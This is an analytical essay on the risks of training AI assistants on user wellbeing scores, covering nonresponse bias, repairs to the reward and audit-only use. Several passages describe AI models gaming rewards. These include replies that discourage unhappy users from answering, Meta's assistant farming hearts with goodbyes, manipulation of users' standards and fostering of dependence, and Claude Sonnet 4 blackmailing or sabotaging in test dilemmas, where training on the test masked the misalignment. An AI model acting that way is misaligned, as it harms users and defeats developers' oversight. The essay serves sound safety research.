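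Honesty doesn't require bluntness either. If an assistant answered a vague question from Helen at two in the morning with a table of survival rates, it would be accurate but cruel, and she might stop reading before she reached anything useful. Kumar and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that a respectful tone makes people less resistant to advice and more willing to engage with it. A kind tone needn't weaken the message. In one of the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, whether a reply took participants' side affected how far they thought they were in the right and how willing they were to make amends, but making the reply warmer and more human did not.

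A better reply would ask Helen what her doctors have told her and how much she wants to know, plainly answer what she asks, and help her write down questions for her oncologist. She will probably still feel worse tonight than after false reassurance. But among replies that leave her equally well informed, the one that hurts least is usually the best, and a wellbeing score could help a developer find it if the developer also measured her understanding.

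Testing Daniel's understanding would achieve much less, because he already knows that his brother is dead. An assistant could hurry him past his grief without leaving him mistaken about anything.

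## Whose answers reach the training data?

If Daniel finds the assistant's cheerful suggestions about holidays hurtful, he may delete the app and never fill in another questionnaire. The training data will then contain no score from him that counts against those suggestions. Training on wellbeing scores can use only the answers of people who respond, and the others might have answered very differently.

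Nonresponse occurs when someone the developer asked does not answer. Attrition is the loss of participants or users between one measurement and the next. Both can cause nonresponse bias, the error that arises when people who answer a survey differ from those who do not. Timing can cause a similar error, because a person's answer depends on when they are asked.

### How large is the error?

A low response rate doesn't bias an average by itself. If happy and unhappy users were equally likely to ignore a questionnaire, the average of the remaining answers would still be about right. The error depends on whether people's chance of answering goes up or down with their score:

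bias of the respondents' mean = covariance of response probability and score ÷ average response probability.

The covariance is positive if people with higher scores tend to answer more often, negative if they tend to answer less often, and zero if scores and response probability are uncorrelated. Because the covariance is divided by the average response probability, the same covariance produces a larger bias when few people answer.

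Suppose an assistant has 10,000 users, who would rate their lives as follows if they all answered:

| Users | Number | Score | Chance of answering | Answers received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doing well | 8,000 | 7 | 20% | 1,600 |
| Unhappy | 2,000 | 3 | 5% | 100 |
| Everyone | 10,000 | 6.2 on average | 17% on average | 1,700 |

The true mean is 6.2, but the 1,700 answers average 6.76, a bias of 0.56 points. The formula gives the same result. Each user's score multiplied by their chance of answering averages 1.15. Subtracting the average chance of answering times the true mean gives the covariance, 1.15 − 0.17 × 6.2 = 0.096. Dividing this by the average chance of answering gives the bias, 0.096 ÷ 0.17 ≈ 0.56.

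More answers would not correct the error. With 1,700 answers, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from 6.72 to 6.81. A million answers would make the interval much narrower, but it would still be centered on the same wrong number. For *What 81,000 people*, Anthropic invited everyone with a Claude.ai account to an interview about AI, and 80,508 people took part. Because people chose whether to take part, the size of the sample doesn't show what the other account holders think.

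If the 100 unhappy respondents also stop answering, the observed mean rises to 7, although nobody is better off. The developer's chart would look the same if all 2,000 unhappy users had risen from 3 to 7.

### Why training makes it worse

An assistant talks to users for weeks before they are asked about their wellbeing, whereas a pollster usually meets people only to ask them questions. The assistant's behaviour can therefore affect whether users stay, whether they answer and when they see the question. Training can then reinforce any behaviour that keeps low scores out of the data.

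Suppose training skips every conversation that has no score. For the rest, it makes a reply more likely if the score was above average and less likely if the score was below. Over many users, the push that training gives to a kind of reply is roughly

push = chance of an answer × (score − average score).

For the unhappy users in the example, with an average score of 6.76, this gives:

| Effect of the reply on an unhappy user | Chance of an answer | Score | Push |
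|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 3 | −0.19 |
| Improves the user's life by two points | 5% | 5 | −0.09 |
| Makes the user more willing to answer | 20% | 3 | −0.75 |
| Puts the user off answering | 0% | None | 0 |

A reply that discourages the user from answering does better than one that improves his life by two points. A reply that makes him more willing to answer does worst, though a developer would badly want to hear from him. To do better than a reply that stops him from answering, a reply would have to raise his score from 3 to above 6.76. These numbers are invented, and few replies would stop anyone from answering completely, but the incentive exists whenever replies can discourage below-average scorers from answering.

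Rewarding changes in score would remove part of this incentive, because a user who stays at 3 would no longer count against the assistant. But the incentive would remain for users who are getting worse. In the earlier example, Ines's WHO-5 score fell by 16 points in the week her mother went into hospital. If she had been too upset to answer that Sunday, the fall would not have reached the training data.

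A reward model also avoids the direct incentive, because it predicts a score for every conversation and the assistant gains nothing when a user doesn't answer. However, the reward model learned from users who did answer. Suppose an older assistant replied to sad messages with a brisk list of tips. Users who felt brushed off closed the app, while those who didn't mind stayed and gave fairly high scores. The reward model would learn to score brisk lists highly, and training would make the new assistant brisker.

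Attrition can raise the average score even if everyone who stays answers. Suppose that 30% of the unhappy users and 5% of the others leave after each new version, and nobody joins. After four versions, 480 unhappy users and about 6,500 others remain, and the average score has risen from 6.2 to 6.7. The developer would then train the fifth version mostly on answers from people who had liked the first four.

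There is little research on how strongly an assistant can affect who answers. In a trial of mood texts by Arévalo Avalos and colleagues, people randomly assigned to receive only the mood question answered it more often than people who also received tips, so the extra messages may have put some people off. Meta's assistant learned to say goodbye when it was trained to get heart reactions from users, which shows that training can pick up on when people give feedback.

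### When the question arrives

Suppose Priya talks to an assistant only on the three evenings a week when she feels low. She would rate her mood at 4 on those evenings and 7 on the other four, so her average for the week is 5.7. A question at the end of each chat records only the 4s. If the assistant gets her to chat every evening, the recorded average rises from 4 to 5.7 even though her moods haven't changed. Training on that average would reward the assistant for improving her mood when it had only got her to chat more often.

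The bias can also go the other way, because someone who closes her laptop in the middle of an upsetting conversation never sees a question that appears at the end. If the question follows every chat, someone who has thirty conversations a week gets ten times as many chances to answer as someone who has three. The scores then describe the average conversation, and the average user may be doing much better or worse.

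### Anthropic's study of Claude users

Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026), published on 2 December, compares Claude users' answers about their wellbeing with how they used the assistant. The company surveyed 2,192 people in March and 624 of them (28%) again in September, according to Faisal's *Anthropic Study of 2,000 Claude Users* (2026).

The study measured life satisfaction, capability (how able people felt), self-knowledge (how well they knew their own views and relied on their own judgement) and relationships. It also asked whether people used AI deliberately or out of habit. The results below come from Faisal and from 虎嗅网's *有了AI之后，你过得更好了吗？* (2026), a detailed summary on a Chinese news site.

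| Measure | People with a positive score in March | Correlation with deliberate use | Change by September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life satisfaction | 70% | 0.17 | Not significant |
| Capability | 92% | 0.21 | Down 0.09 on a five-point scale |
| Self-knowledge | 85% | 0.36 | Not significant |
| Relationships | 60% | 0.29 | Not significant |

Life satisfaction was about the same as in surveys of the general public. Time spent on Claude.ai had almost no relationship with any of the four measures, even among the heaviest users. Capability fell most among people aged 18 to 24, by 0.27 points. In interviews about skills, 80% of participants said they had gained or improved a skill, but 15% said they had got worse at one. That share was 25% in the youngest group and 7% among people aged 45 and over.

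People who reported losing a skill did not rate their overall capability significantly lower than other people rated theirs. Anthropic suggests that they may count what they can do with AI as their own ability. If so, a capability score could miss a loss of skill even if everyone answered.

Capability fell from 4.21 in March to 4.12 in September among the same 624 people, so a change in who answered can't explain the fall. But these people were 28% of the March sample, and the other 72% may have changed differently. If their capability had risen by 0.04 points, the average for the whole March sample would not have fallen. If it had fallen by 0.22, the true decline would be twice the reported one.

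The March sample also has a gap. It consisted of people who were using Claude at the time, so it probably missed anyone who had given up on Claude because it made their life worse. The weak relationship between time spent and wellbeing is therefore reassuring about current users, but provides little evidence about those who left.

Anthropic acknowledges that the study is observational, so it can't show whether AI use affects wellbeing or wellbeing affects AI use, and that it had no comparison group of people who don't use Claude and no objective test of skills. It also notes that many young people start school or a new job in September, which may affect how capable they feel. *Anthropic甩出重磅报告！用了Claude半年，有人觉得自己变傻了？* (2026), on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, adds that Anthropic wrote the questions itself and that their internal consistency (how closely the answers to a scale's items agree) was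 moderate, with a Cronbach's alpha of 0.60 to 0.69 out of a maximum of 1. The public health researcher Jon-Patrick Allem, whom Faisal quotes, said that established questionnaires would have been fairly easy to use.

Neither Faisal nor the two Chinese sites mention any use of the answers in training. Anthropic's *societal impacts*, a page about the team's research, describes a less direct connection, in which findings lead to changes in Claude's behaviour, new evaluations and product improvements. Researchers who know that most of the sample is missing can then decide how much to trust a result. A training algorithm given the same 624 pairs of scores would not account for the missing part of the sample unless someone had designed it to.

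### Dropout from health apps

Participants commonly drop out of health app trials. *Differential attrition and engagement in randomized controlled trials of occupational mental health* concludes that researchers planning trials of smartphone therapies should expect to lose between a quarter and a third of participants. *Rates of Attrition and Dropout in App-Based Interventions for Chronic Disease* reports a pooled dropout rate of 43% for apps for managing chronic diseases, with higher rates in everyday use than in trials that gave participants a lot of support.

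Many people drop out before a developer can collect much data from them. In *Usability and feasibility of a cognitive-behavioral mobile app for ADHD in adults*, about 54% of those who consented had dropped out before the week 7 assessment: 14% never managed to enrol with the app, another 36% left before week 2, and only 4% left between then and the assessment. A developer who started collecting scores in week 2 would miss half the people who consented and see little attrition among the rest.

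Smartphone chatbots seem to keep more of their participants than other smartphone interventions do. *Attrition in Conversational Agent–Delivered Mental Health Interventions* found that 17% of participants dropped out across 11 studies of smartphone chatbots, and 14% in the short-term ones. For smartphone interventions in general, it cites rates of 24% in short-term studies and 36% in long-term ones. But people in trials, unlike ordinary users of an assistant, have agreed to take part, and researchers often remind them to answer. Few of Meta's users gave feedback as simple as a heart.

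None of these rates shows the direction of the bias. People may leave because they feel worse, because they have recovered or because they have bought a new phone. To determine the direction, researchers need scores from the people who would normally be missing.

### What therapy services learned from complete scores

*Improving access to psychological therapy* (Clark, Layard and colleagues, 2009) evaluated two new talking-therapy services for depression and anxiety in England, one in Doncaster and one in Newham, London. Services like these had often lost track of patients who stopped coming before their final assessment, so the two sites asked patients to complete the PHQ-9 and the GAD-7, the depression and anxiety questionnaires, at every session. If someone left early, the service already had a recent score.

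Among patients who came at least twice and had finished with the service, this produced final scores for 99.6% in Doncaster and 88.3% in Newham. The sites also used a broader symptom questionnaire and an employment questionnaire in the older way, at assessment, every sixth session and the end of treatment. Far fewer patients completed those at the end:

| Questionnaire | Doncaster | Newham |
|---|---|---|
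| Depression and anxiety, every session | 99.6% | 88.3% |
| Broad symptom questionnaire, occasionally | 6% | 56% |
| Employment questionnaire, occasionally | 27% | 54% |

Clark and colleagues could therefore look up how patients missing from the older system had fared. In all but one comparison, these patients had improved significantly less than patients with complete data. On average, those with complete data improved 1.72 times as much, although the ratio ranged from 1.09 to 2.47. Patients with missing data had also attended fewer sessions, which may partly explain why they improved less.

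This suggests that earlier services had overestimated how much they helped. *Update on the Improving Access to Psychological Therapies programme in England* reports that those services had outcome data for under 40% of patients, compared with 97% once the new system had spread across the country. If the ratio of 1.72 held in a service with data on 40% of its patients, the average improvement it measured would be about a third larger than the true average.

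The 99.6% figure leaves out patients who attended fewer than two sessions. Of the 3,102 suitable patients who finished with the Doncaster service over the same period, 877 never attended and 571 came only once. The service had scores from before and after treatment for only 53% of the 3,102. Some of the others had agreed that they needed no further treatment, and some could not be reached. An AI assistant's developer could similarly report nearly complete data by leaving out everyone who tried the assistant once and disliked it.

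An assistant could copy the English system by asking a single question at the start of each conversation, before anything in that conversation could put the user off. But this would still miss the effect of the last conversation before a user stops using the assistant, which may be the reason they stopped.

### Remedies and their assumptions

In the worked example, 83% of the scores are missing. Based on the answers alone, the true mean on a scale from 0 to 10 could be anywhere from 1.15, if all the missing scores were 0, to 9.45, if they were all 10. The only ways to narrow this range are to collect more answers or to make assumptions about the missing ones.

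Random prompts can correct bias from when people are asked. The developer picks the moments in advance and sends the question outside the chat, so Priya's good evenings are as likely to be selected as her bad ones. This works if people's chance of answering doesn't depend on how they feel when the prompt arrives. A man who ignores his phone whenever he is miserable will still seem happier than he is, and the 10,000 users in the example would still appear to average 6.76.

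Payment can bring in people who would otherwise not respond, and the review of occupational trials found that it may influence dropout. But payment reduces the bias only if it brings in enough of the people whose scores are missing. Suppose it raises the response rate from 20% to 50% among users who are doing well, and from 5% to 10% among unhappy ones. The overall response rate rises from 17% to 42%, but the observed mean rises from 6.76 to 6.81, slightly further from the true mean. Payment must also not change people's answers, which is doubtful if some click through the questions for the money.

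Weighting gives more influence to answers from groups that rarely respond. If each unhappy respondent counted 20 times and each of the others 5 times, the example would give exactly 6.2. But the developer doesn't know which silent users are unhappy, so it is hard to know whose answers to weight more. It might know their age, country and hours of use. Weighting by these traits works if, among users who match on them, those who answer have the same average score as those who don't.

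An earlier wellbeing score would be a better basis for the weights, but matching people on their first score might not be enough, because patients who went missing from the English data differed in how much they improved. Weighting also fails completely if a group stops answering, since there are no answers to weight. In training, the weights need constant updating because each new version of the assistant may change who responds. Counting one unhappy user's answer 20 times also multiplies the effect of any chance event that affected her score that week.

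Some trials fill in the missing scores instead. *Implementing NICE guidelines for the psychological treatment of depression and anxiety disorders* describes how English services used a patient's last available score, which assumes that people stay as they were when they left. In Doncaster, patients who answered a later survey had averaged 7.4 on the PHQ-9 at their last session and 8.7 about ten months afterwards, so the last score somewhat understated their later symptoms. *Digital therapeutics for mental health* reports that drug trials have increasingly replaced this method with statistical models that use the available data to account for dropout. These models can be much better, but they still depend on assumptions about why people left.

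Contacting people who left is the most direct remedy. In the example, a random sample of a few hundred of the 8,300 silent users would be enough, provided that everyone in it answered. Their average would be about 6.1, and combining it with the average of the 1,700 original answers, weighted by group size, would give 6.2.

Some people won't answer, so using the results means assuming that those who do resemble those who don't. The Doncaster service posted questionnaires to a random 893 former patients and phoned those who didn't reply, but got data from only 51%. These people had been doing slightly better at the end of treatment than the full group. In Newham, where 36% responded, the researchers found no such difference, although only 60 people had answered. Follow-up of this kind is also too slow and expensive to supply a reward for each of an assistant's replies. Its best use would be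 to estimate how wrong the ordinary scores are.

Counting every missing answer as a bad score of 3 removes the incentive to silence unhappy users, who contribute a 3 whether or not they answer. But the observed mean in the example falls to 3.64, and raising the response rate of cheerful users from 20% to 30% would add 0.32 points. Raising every unhappy user's wellbeing by two points would add only 0.02, because so few of them answer. Training would therefore favour an assistant that pestered cheerful people to fill in the questionnaire.

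The method assumes that people who don't answer are doing badly. Some are, and a missed answer from someone who usually responds may be a warning sign. But if a man used an assistant to get through his divorce, made new friends and no longer needs it, the method would give him a 3 every week from then on. A reward that counts his departure as a failure would train the assistant to keep him using it.

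## Can the reward be repaired?

Counting missing answers as bad scores corrects one fault in the reward and creates another. The repairs researchers have proposed for other hazards involve similar trade-offs. Most need information that developers don't have, and few are supported by evidence from real users.

### Several measures at once

A reward could combine the user's score with other evidence, such as a relative's or clinician's report, a record of what the user did, and later regret. A trick that raises only one measure then earns less. Suppose a developer tracks changes in Tomas's life satisfaction, his sister's view of how he is doing, and the time he spends with friends, all on comparable scales:

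| What the assistant does | Tomas | Sister | Friends | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helps him arrange evenings with friends | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| Mentions lonelier newcomers | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Mentions them and encourages him to tell his sister that he is doing well | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.53 | 0 |

Averaging the three changes gives the evenings a higher reward than the remarks about lonelier people, until the assistant also influences what his sister hears. Rewarding the lowest of the three changes is harder to game. But it would give no credit for helping Leila judge herself more kindly if nothing else in her life changed, and the reward could depend on one noisy measure.

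Relatives could help to reveal dependence, since Nadia's sister would notice that the calls had stopped. They are less useful for bad news, because Helen's family may also feel better if she expects a cure. They would also have to agree to take part, and Walter has nobody to ask. Asking users about regret has a similar limit, because Helen can't regret missing a real choice about chemotherapy if she never learns that she had one.

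Anderson and colleagues recommend separate targets for helpfulness, support, truthfulness, well-judged uncertainty and the user's agency, but they don't test such a reward. Meta's training on hearts, helpfulness and safety is the nearest test with real users, though hearts measure approval rather than wellbeing. Han and colleagues found that hearts and helpfulness tended to go together, while hearts and safety tended to conflict. They concluded that some trade-off seems unavoidable, because effort put into raising one reward leaves less for the others.

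### Rating advice after its consequences

If Omar rates the assistant on the evening it encourages him to keep his café open, he is partly rating his own forecast, which the assistant has just influenced. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, propose collecting the rating after the consequences are known. Real consequences take time, and exposing people to bad ones would be unethical, so the researchers simulate them:

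1. The assistant advises a simulated user.
2. The user makes a decision.
3. Another model simulates the result of that decision, without using the conversation.
4. A rater sees the result and then judges the advice.

The assistant can affect the result only through the user's decision, so sounding optimistic doesn't improve it. The simulation may contain errors, but the assistant gains nothing by distorting it.

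Liang and colleagues tried this with advice on shopping, restaurants and online courses. In the shopping task, a user might need a television with 8K resolution and ask the assistant which models have it. The benefit to the user was −1 for buying an unsuitable product and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable product, it was the lowest suitable price divided by the price paid. A small model trained on immediate ratings from simulated users reached an average satisfaction of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but the average benefit was −0.71. With hindsight ratings, which simulated users gave after seeing the simulated consequences, satisfaction was 0.41 and the benefit was 0.18. The benefit was still 0.12 when the small model simulated the consequences itself.

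The researchers then had 200 people do shopping tasks with models trained in each way. They measured regret by whether buyers chose to return the product.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the result (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction afterwards (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Benefit to the user (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
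| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

This is encouraging evidence from real people, who could hardly tell the two models apart until they learned the result. But the training ratings came from simulated users, and participants chose from a few set questions and read answers generated in advance.

The method should work best where consequences are easy to check. A television either has 8K resolution or doesn't, and a simulation could show Omar's empty bank account. It is harder to simulate how satisfied Tomas will be in six months. Simulated users in the PRISM-X study did not predict well what particular people preferred. If the developer waits and asks Tomas himself, he will judge the consequences by the standard he has then, even if the assistant has lowered it.

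The theory behind the method doesn't cover that case, because it treats the user's preferences as fixed. It does show how quickly the error shrinks as the rater sees further ahead. If each month counts nine-tenths as much as the one before, a rater who sees seven months of consequences misses 48% of the total weight (0.9⁷), and one who sees 25 months misses 7%.

*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) uses a much quicker form of "hindsight", in which the model reconsiders its reply after seeing the user's next message, such as a complaint that they had asked for only yes or no. This can correct a misunderstanding, but Omar's next message won't reveal that his café is going to fail.

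### Giving no credit for changed standards

A different repair deals directly with influence on the user. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, start from a diagram of causes. For a wellbeing score, it would have two paths:

- reply → the user's life → score
- reply → the user's standards and mood → score

Ordinary training rewards the assistant for effects along both paths. A path-specific objective counts only the path through the user's life. It asks what the score would have been if the reply had changed the user's life, but the user's standards and mood had developed as they would have after some default reply:

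credit = score(new life, default standards and mood) − score(default life, default standards and mood).

Tomas's credit is 5.5 − 5 = 0.5 for the evenings with friends and 5 − 5 = 0 for the remarks about lonelier newcomers.

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate path-specific objectives with a simulated agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts, but a person is blocking the short path. Ordinary training teaches the agent to push the person into a river, which earns 10 points. With the path-specific objective, the agent gets no credit for moving the person, so it takes the long way and earns 1 point. If the person falls in by accident, the agent takes the short path. In the same way, an assistant could notice that Daniel is grieving and adapt its reply, but it would earn nothing for making him feel better.

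That is also a drawback, because comfort can be good for people. The method would give no reward for the effect of Leila's therapy on her standards, however much she valued it. It also doesn't correct for dependence that changes the user's life rather than their standards. Nadia rings her sister less, for example, but her standards may not have changed.

Removing the incentive to influence people doesn't prevent accidental influence. The researchers also simulated a recommender system whose users became more interested in whatever it showed them. The path-specific objective slowed the drift in users' tastes without meaningfully reducing accuracy, but even random recommendations caused some drift. The method is therefore safe only if accidental influence is unlikely to do harm, which is hard to establish when the influence is on people's standards.

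An even bigger obstacle is that nobody observes how Tomas would rate his new life by the standards he would otherwise have had. Beyond a single step, experiments can't generally reveal this without further assumptions. Farquhar and colleagues suggest simulating a trusted default system, forecasting how people would normally change, or freezing their starting state. A developer could also ask Tomas to rate the same description of a stranger's life every few months. If his rating rose, his standards would probably have fallen, although he might judge a stranger's life differently from his own.

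Freezing people's standards is the simplest option, but it can lock them into preferences they would have outgrown. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit in their work on influenceable rewards. A man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would dislike the life if he became one. If his original preferences are the standard, an assistant should keep pushing him towards poetry.

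The published tests used small artificial environments, and there seems to be no test on a language model with real users. *MONA* (2025) describes a simpler way to limit credit for later effects. Each action receives its immediate reward plus an overseer's estimate of how much the action improved future prospects. The assistant has no reason to learn a slow strategy whose value the overseer can't see, such as gradually lowering Tomas's standards. It can still learn tricks that work in one step, and the method depends on the overseer knowing what will help.

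### Penalties for shifting preferences

A developer could instead lower the reward when users' preferences change, even if the change was accidental. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, train a model on users' past choices to predict how their preferences would change under a new recommender. They then compare the predicted change with "safe shifts", baselines they trust not to be particularly harmful. One baseline is no change in preferences. Another is the change expected under random recommendations, which stand in for having no recommender.

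In a simulation, a recommender trained only for long-term engagement scored 7.49 by users' current tastes but −0.08 by their original ones. When training also took both baselines into account, it scored 5.28 by current tastes and 6.21 by original ones. It got less engagement, but no longer gained most of it by changing what people liked.

These users were simulated, and the researchers had designed the simulation so that manipulating users would increase the recommender's reward. The learned model of users also overestimated one unpenalised recommender's combined score, putting it at 7.17 when the true figure was 3.36. The model still ranked the penalised recommender higher, but a developer relying on its estimates would have underestimated the damage.

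For a wellbeing score, the reward could be

change in score − w × part of the change due to changed standards.

With a penalty weight of w, Tomas's assistant would earn 1.0 − w for remarks about lonelier newcomers and 0.5 for the evenings, so training would favour the evenings only if w exceeded 0.5. Setting w = 1 would remove the reward for the remarks, but it would also remove the reward for the change in Leila's standards that raises her rating from 4 to 6. Carroll and colleagues accept that no list of safe shifts will be complete, so the penalty will discourage some harmless changes.

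Applying this penalty to an assistant requires a record of how users' standards change and a baseline for how they would have changed without the assistant. Random text can't provide that baseline. People on a waiting list could provide one for the group, but not for an individual user such as Leila. There seems to be no published test of this penalty on a language model with real users.

### Constraints and limits on training

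Helpfulness, like honesty, could be a strict constraint instead of one term in a weighted sum. To stop the repeated goodbyes, Han and colleagues suggest rewarding predicted hearts only when a reply scores highly for helpfulness. They expect this to allow a goodbye at the end of a conversation but not on every turn. They left the idea for later work.

A similar constraint could limit dependence. A developer might accept only versions whose hidden loss, measured during a break, is below 0.2 points. Nadia's original assistant scores 6.5 but fails because her hidden loss is 1.0. The version that encourages her to ring her sister scores 6.4 and passes. Measuring hidden loss requires a trial with a break for every candidate version, so this constraint can help developers choose between finished versions but can't guide training reply by reply. A constraint on false statements can be applied to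 each reply, but it doesn't prevent misleading omissions. As Laidlaw and colleagues point out, constraints move the difficulty from designing a reward to choosing the constraints.

Limiting how far training moves the model has the advantage that nobody needs to list the bad habits in advance. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that, with both rises measured in standard deviations,

rise in true goal ≥ (rise in proxy − √((1 − r²) × χ²)) ÷ r.

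Here r is the correlation between the proxy and the true goal before training. The term χ² measures how far training has changed the system's actions and the situations they lead to. These examples use invented values:

| Correlation r | Change χ² | Rise in proxy | Guaranteed minimum change in true goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.9 | +0.38 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 1.1 | −0.13 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.9 | −0.18 |

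A negative minimum means only that the proof can't rule out a fall in wellbeing. With a correlation of 0.8, moving further from the original model raises the proxy but removes the guarantee, and with a correlation of 0.3, even the smaller change is too large for the guarantee to hold. To use the formula, a developer would need to know the correlation between scores and true wellbeing. A high correlation across users wouldn't help much, because it would mostly reflect differences between people that no reply can change.

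The researchers tested such limits on a language model, with a large reward model standing in for the true goal and a smaller one as the proxy. No real users took part. Training without a limit lowered the true score from 16.4 to 9.2. Training with the usual penalty for drift raised it from 16.4 to 16.8, and training with a penalty based on χ² raised it to 16.9. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) derives another objective that gives a cautious lower bound on the true improvement, again assuming a known correlation.

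The usual penalty measures only changes in the replies, which may be too narrow for an assistant that talks to people for months. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, slightly lower insulin doses looked like a small change at each step, but together they took patients' glucose far outside the healthy range. A brief remark about lonely people could have a similar cumulative effect. Laidlaw and colleagues recommend limiting changes in the situations a system brings about. For a wellbeing reward, that would mean tracking users' lives and standards, which the developer finds hard to measure.

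### Lessons from group trials

A developer could also keep individual scores out of training. Suppose it randomly assigns users to two versions of an assistant, one of which more often suggests that lonely users contact someone they know. If users of that version are doing better than the others three months later, staff can decide to train future versions to make such suggestions. Training then uses a general lesson that staff have read and can reject.

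This makes it much harder for an assistant to learn to target a susceptible minority, because the training algorithm gets no data on whose score rose after which reply. It also limits how strongly anyone optimises the score, since a company that ran 20 trials a year would make only 20 choices.

Learning this way is slow, and detecting small effects requires very large trials. Even then, about one in 20 habits with no effect would produce a statistically significant difference by chance. An average can hide harm to a few people, and people who leave can still distort it. The trial could also favour reminding users that others are lonelier. Staff would probably reject that lesson if they saw it in writing, but they might not notice that a vaguer one, such as "help users keep things in perspective", includes it.

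Several trials with language models and real people have produced possible lessons. In the four-week experiment by Kirk and colleagues, for example, a relationship-seeking manner improved mood after each chat but not emotional health at the end of the month. The researchers compared existing versions of a model; they didn't train a new assistant on the lesson and test whether its users did better.

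*Long-term Measurements* (2026) expresses the hope that long-running studies will lead to "evaluation targets that can be optimized against". Staff who use such a target to choose between a few understandable habits can still reject a bad one, but most of that protection is lost when an algorithm optimises the target over a million examples. The model can also overapply a good lesson. For example, a model rewarded for encouraging contact with other people might tell a user in every reply to ring her sister.

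### Would a small weight be better than current rewards?

Every available objective has flaws, so a wellbeing reward should be compared with the rewards developers use now. The best argument for giving a wellbeing reward a small weight is that current rewards mostly score a reply before its consequences are known. Users tend to approve of conversations that could undermine their judgement, and Sharma and colleagues suggest making users' empowerment an explicit part of reward models.

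A wellbeing score collected weeks later, outside the chat, could add some of the missing information. It might count against the advice that led to the pharmacist losing her job, or the encouragement that kept Omar's café open. Even if the score were sometimes wrong, it could improve the overall reward if its errors differed from those of approval ratings. A small weight, an honesty constraint and a limit on drift would restrict the damage from gaming. Meta's experience gives this some support, since a weight of 0.1 on hearts increased their number without the obvious gaming seen at 0.3.

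The main problem is that a weight small enough to be safe may be too small to do much good. Suppose a soothing reply scores 0.2 higher than an honest one on a reward that favours what users like, but 1.0 lower on later wellbeing. With weights of 0.7 and 0.1, the soothing reply gains 0.14 and loses 0.10, so training still favours it. Raising the wellbeing weight to 0.3 reverses the result, but it also gives the assistant three times as much to gain from gaming the score. (The right weights would depend on the scales of the two rewards.)

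Meta's result also looks less reassuring on closer inspection. The moderate version increased hearts by 9.7%, but the 95% confidence interval ran from roughly 1% to 19%, even with a million prompts per version. The moderate version's use of "bye" still nearly tripled. Wellbeing scores are also harder than hearts to trace to particular replies, so a reward model might rely on the user's earlier mood or signs of attachment instead. The small weight might then do little for Omar while still encouraging Nadia's dependence.

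The developer can also improve on current rewards without rewarding individual wellbeing scores, by giving approval less weight, constraining dishonesty and training on lessons from group trials. Giving the scores a small weight is justified only if it adds something to those changes, and no published experiment shows that it does. A fair test would randomly assign users to assistants that differed only in that weight, then compare the users after a year on outcomes that neither assistant had been trained to improve, including how people managed during a break from using it.

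## What changes if the scores are used only for auditing?

If a developer uses wellbeing scores only for auditing, the assistant doesn't learn from them, so they remain better evidence of how its users are doing than if it had been trained on them. Suppose Tomas's assistant learned only from experts' ratings of its replies. It might still sometimes mention lonelier newcomers, but not because training had rewarded it for raising his life satisfaction score. A rise in his score would be more likely to reflect a better life, and a fall would be a reason to look for harm.

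The Alignment Forum post *validating against a misalignment detector is very different* uses arithmetic to compare training AI systems against a test for unintended goals with using the test only for auditing. The same arithmetic applies to a wellbeing audit. Suppose a developer has 100 ideas for training an assistant, only ten of which would produce one that is good for its users, and the audit passes 90% of good assistants and 10% of harmful ones.

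| Effect on users | Versions | Versions that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 10 | 9 |
| Harmful | 90 | 9 |

If the developer tries ideas at random, discards every version that fails and releases the first that passes, that version has a 50% chance of being good. If the developer trains each version to pass, and harmful versions need only a slight change to pass, nearly every version passes and the chance that the released one is good drops to 10%. The post compares this to looking for a French speaker by asking strangers to translate a phrase. The test works if you stop people in the street, but not if you put the phrase on a poster with a £1,000,000 prize, because anyone can look up the translation.

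The 50% figure depends on some of the ideas being good. A comment under the post points out that ideas may well succeed or fail together. If all of them are harmful, a developer who tries 20 still has an 88% chance of finding one that passes, so an audit needs a limit on retries.

A score kept out of training can still share the reward's faults. *when is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to the post, argues that ordinary training objectives already contain many proxies for what one wants to measure. For example, flattery can raise both approval and mood, so mood is a weak audit of an assistant trained on approval. Training would be less likely to accidentally raise time spent with friends, or scores reported during a break from the assistant.

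### Training on the test

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared a test that resembled the training data with separate audits. The test used fictional dilemmas in which a model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, did such things 22% of the time. Training it on about 10,000 similar cases in which the assistant behaved well lowered the rate only to 15%. When the examples also gave ethical reasons, the rate fell to 3%, and with more of them to about 1%.

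On separate automated audits, this training did not reduce misbehaviour. Kutasov and colleagues call it risky because such methods "reduce our ability to detect misalignment" while doing little to reduce the misalignment itself. They got the same improvement on the test with one twenty-eighth as much data by training on conversations in which the assistant advised a user facing an ethical dilemma. That model also did better on a broader audit, without which the two methods would have looked equally good.

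Training on a measure doesn't always have such narrow effects. OpenAI found that rewarding models for beneficial traits improved their behaviour well beyond the training situations. But a developer needs a separate measure to tell whether an improvement is broad or narrow. These experiments tested what models do rather than how users feel, so they support keeping some measures out of training in general, but they don't show how quickly a wellbeing score would lose its value.

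### Choosing the best version

Even if the scores aren't used in training, they can still influence the developer's decisions. Suppose the developer builds 20 versions of an assistant, asks 10,000 users of each to rate their lives from 0 to 10, and releases the version with the highest average. If individual answers have a standard deviation of 2, each average has a standard error of 2 ÷ √10,000 = 0.02 points. Even if all 20 versions are equally good, the highest-scoring one will be about 1.9 standard errors, or 0.037 points, above average by luck. That is nearly twice the effect of an assistant that raises the ratings of one in fifty users by a full point.

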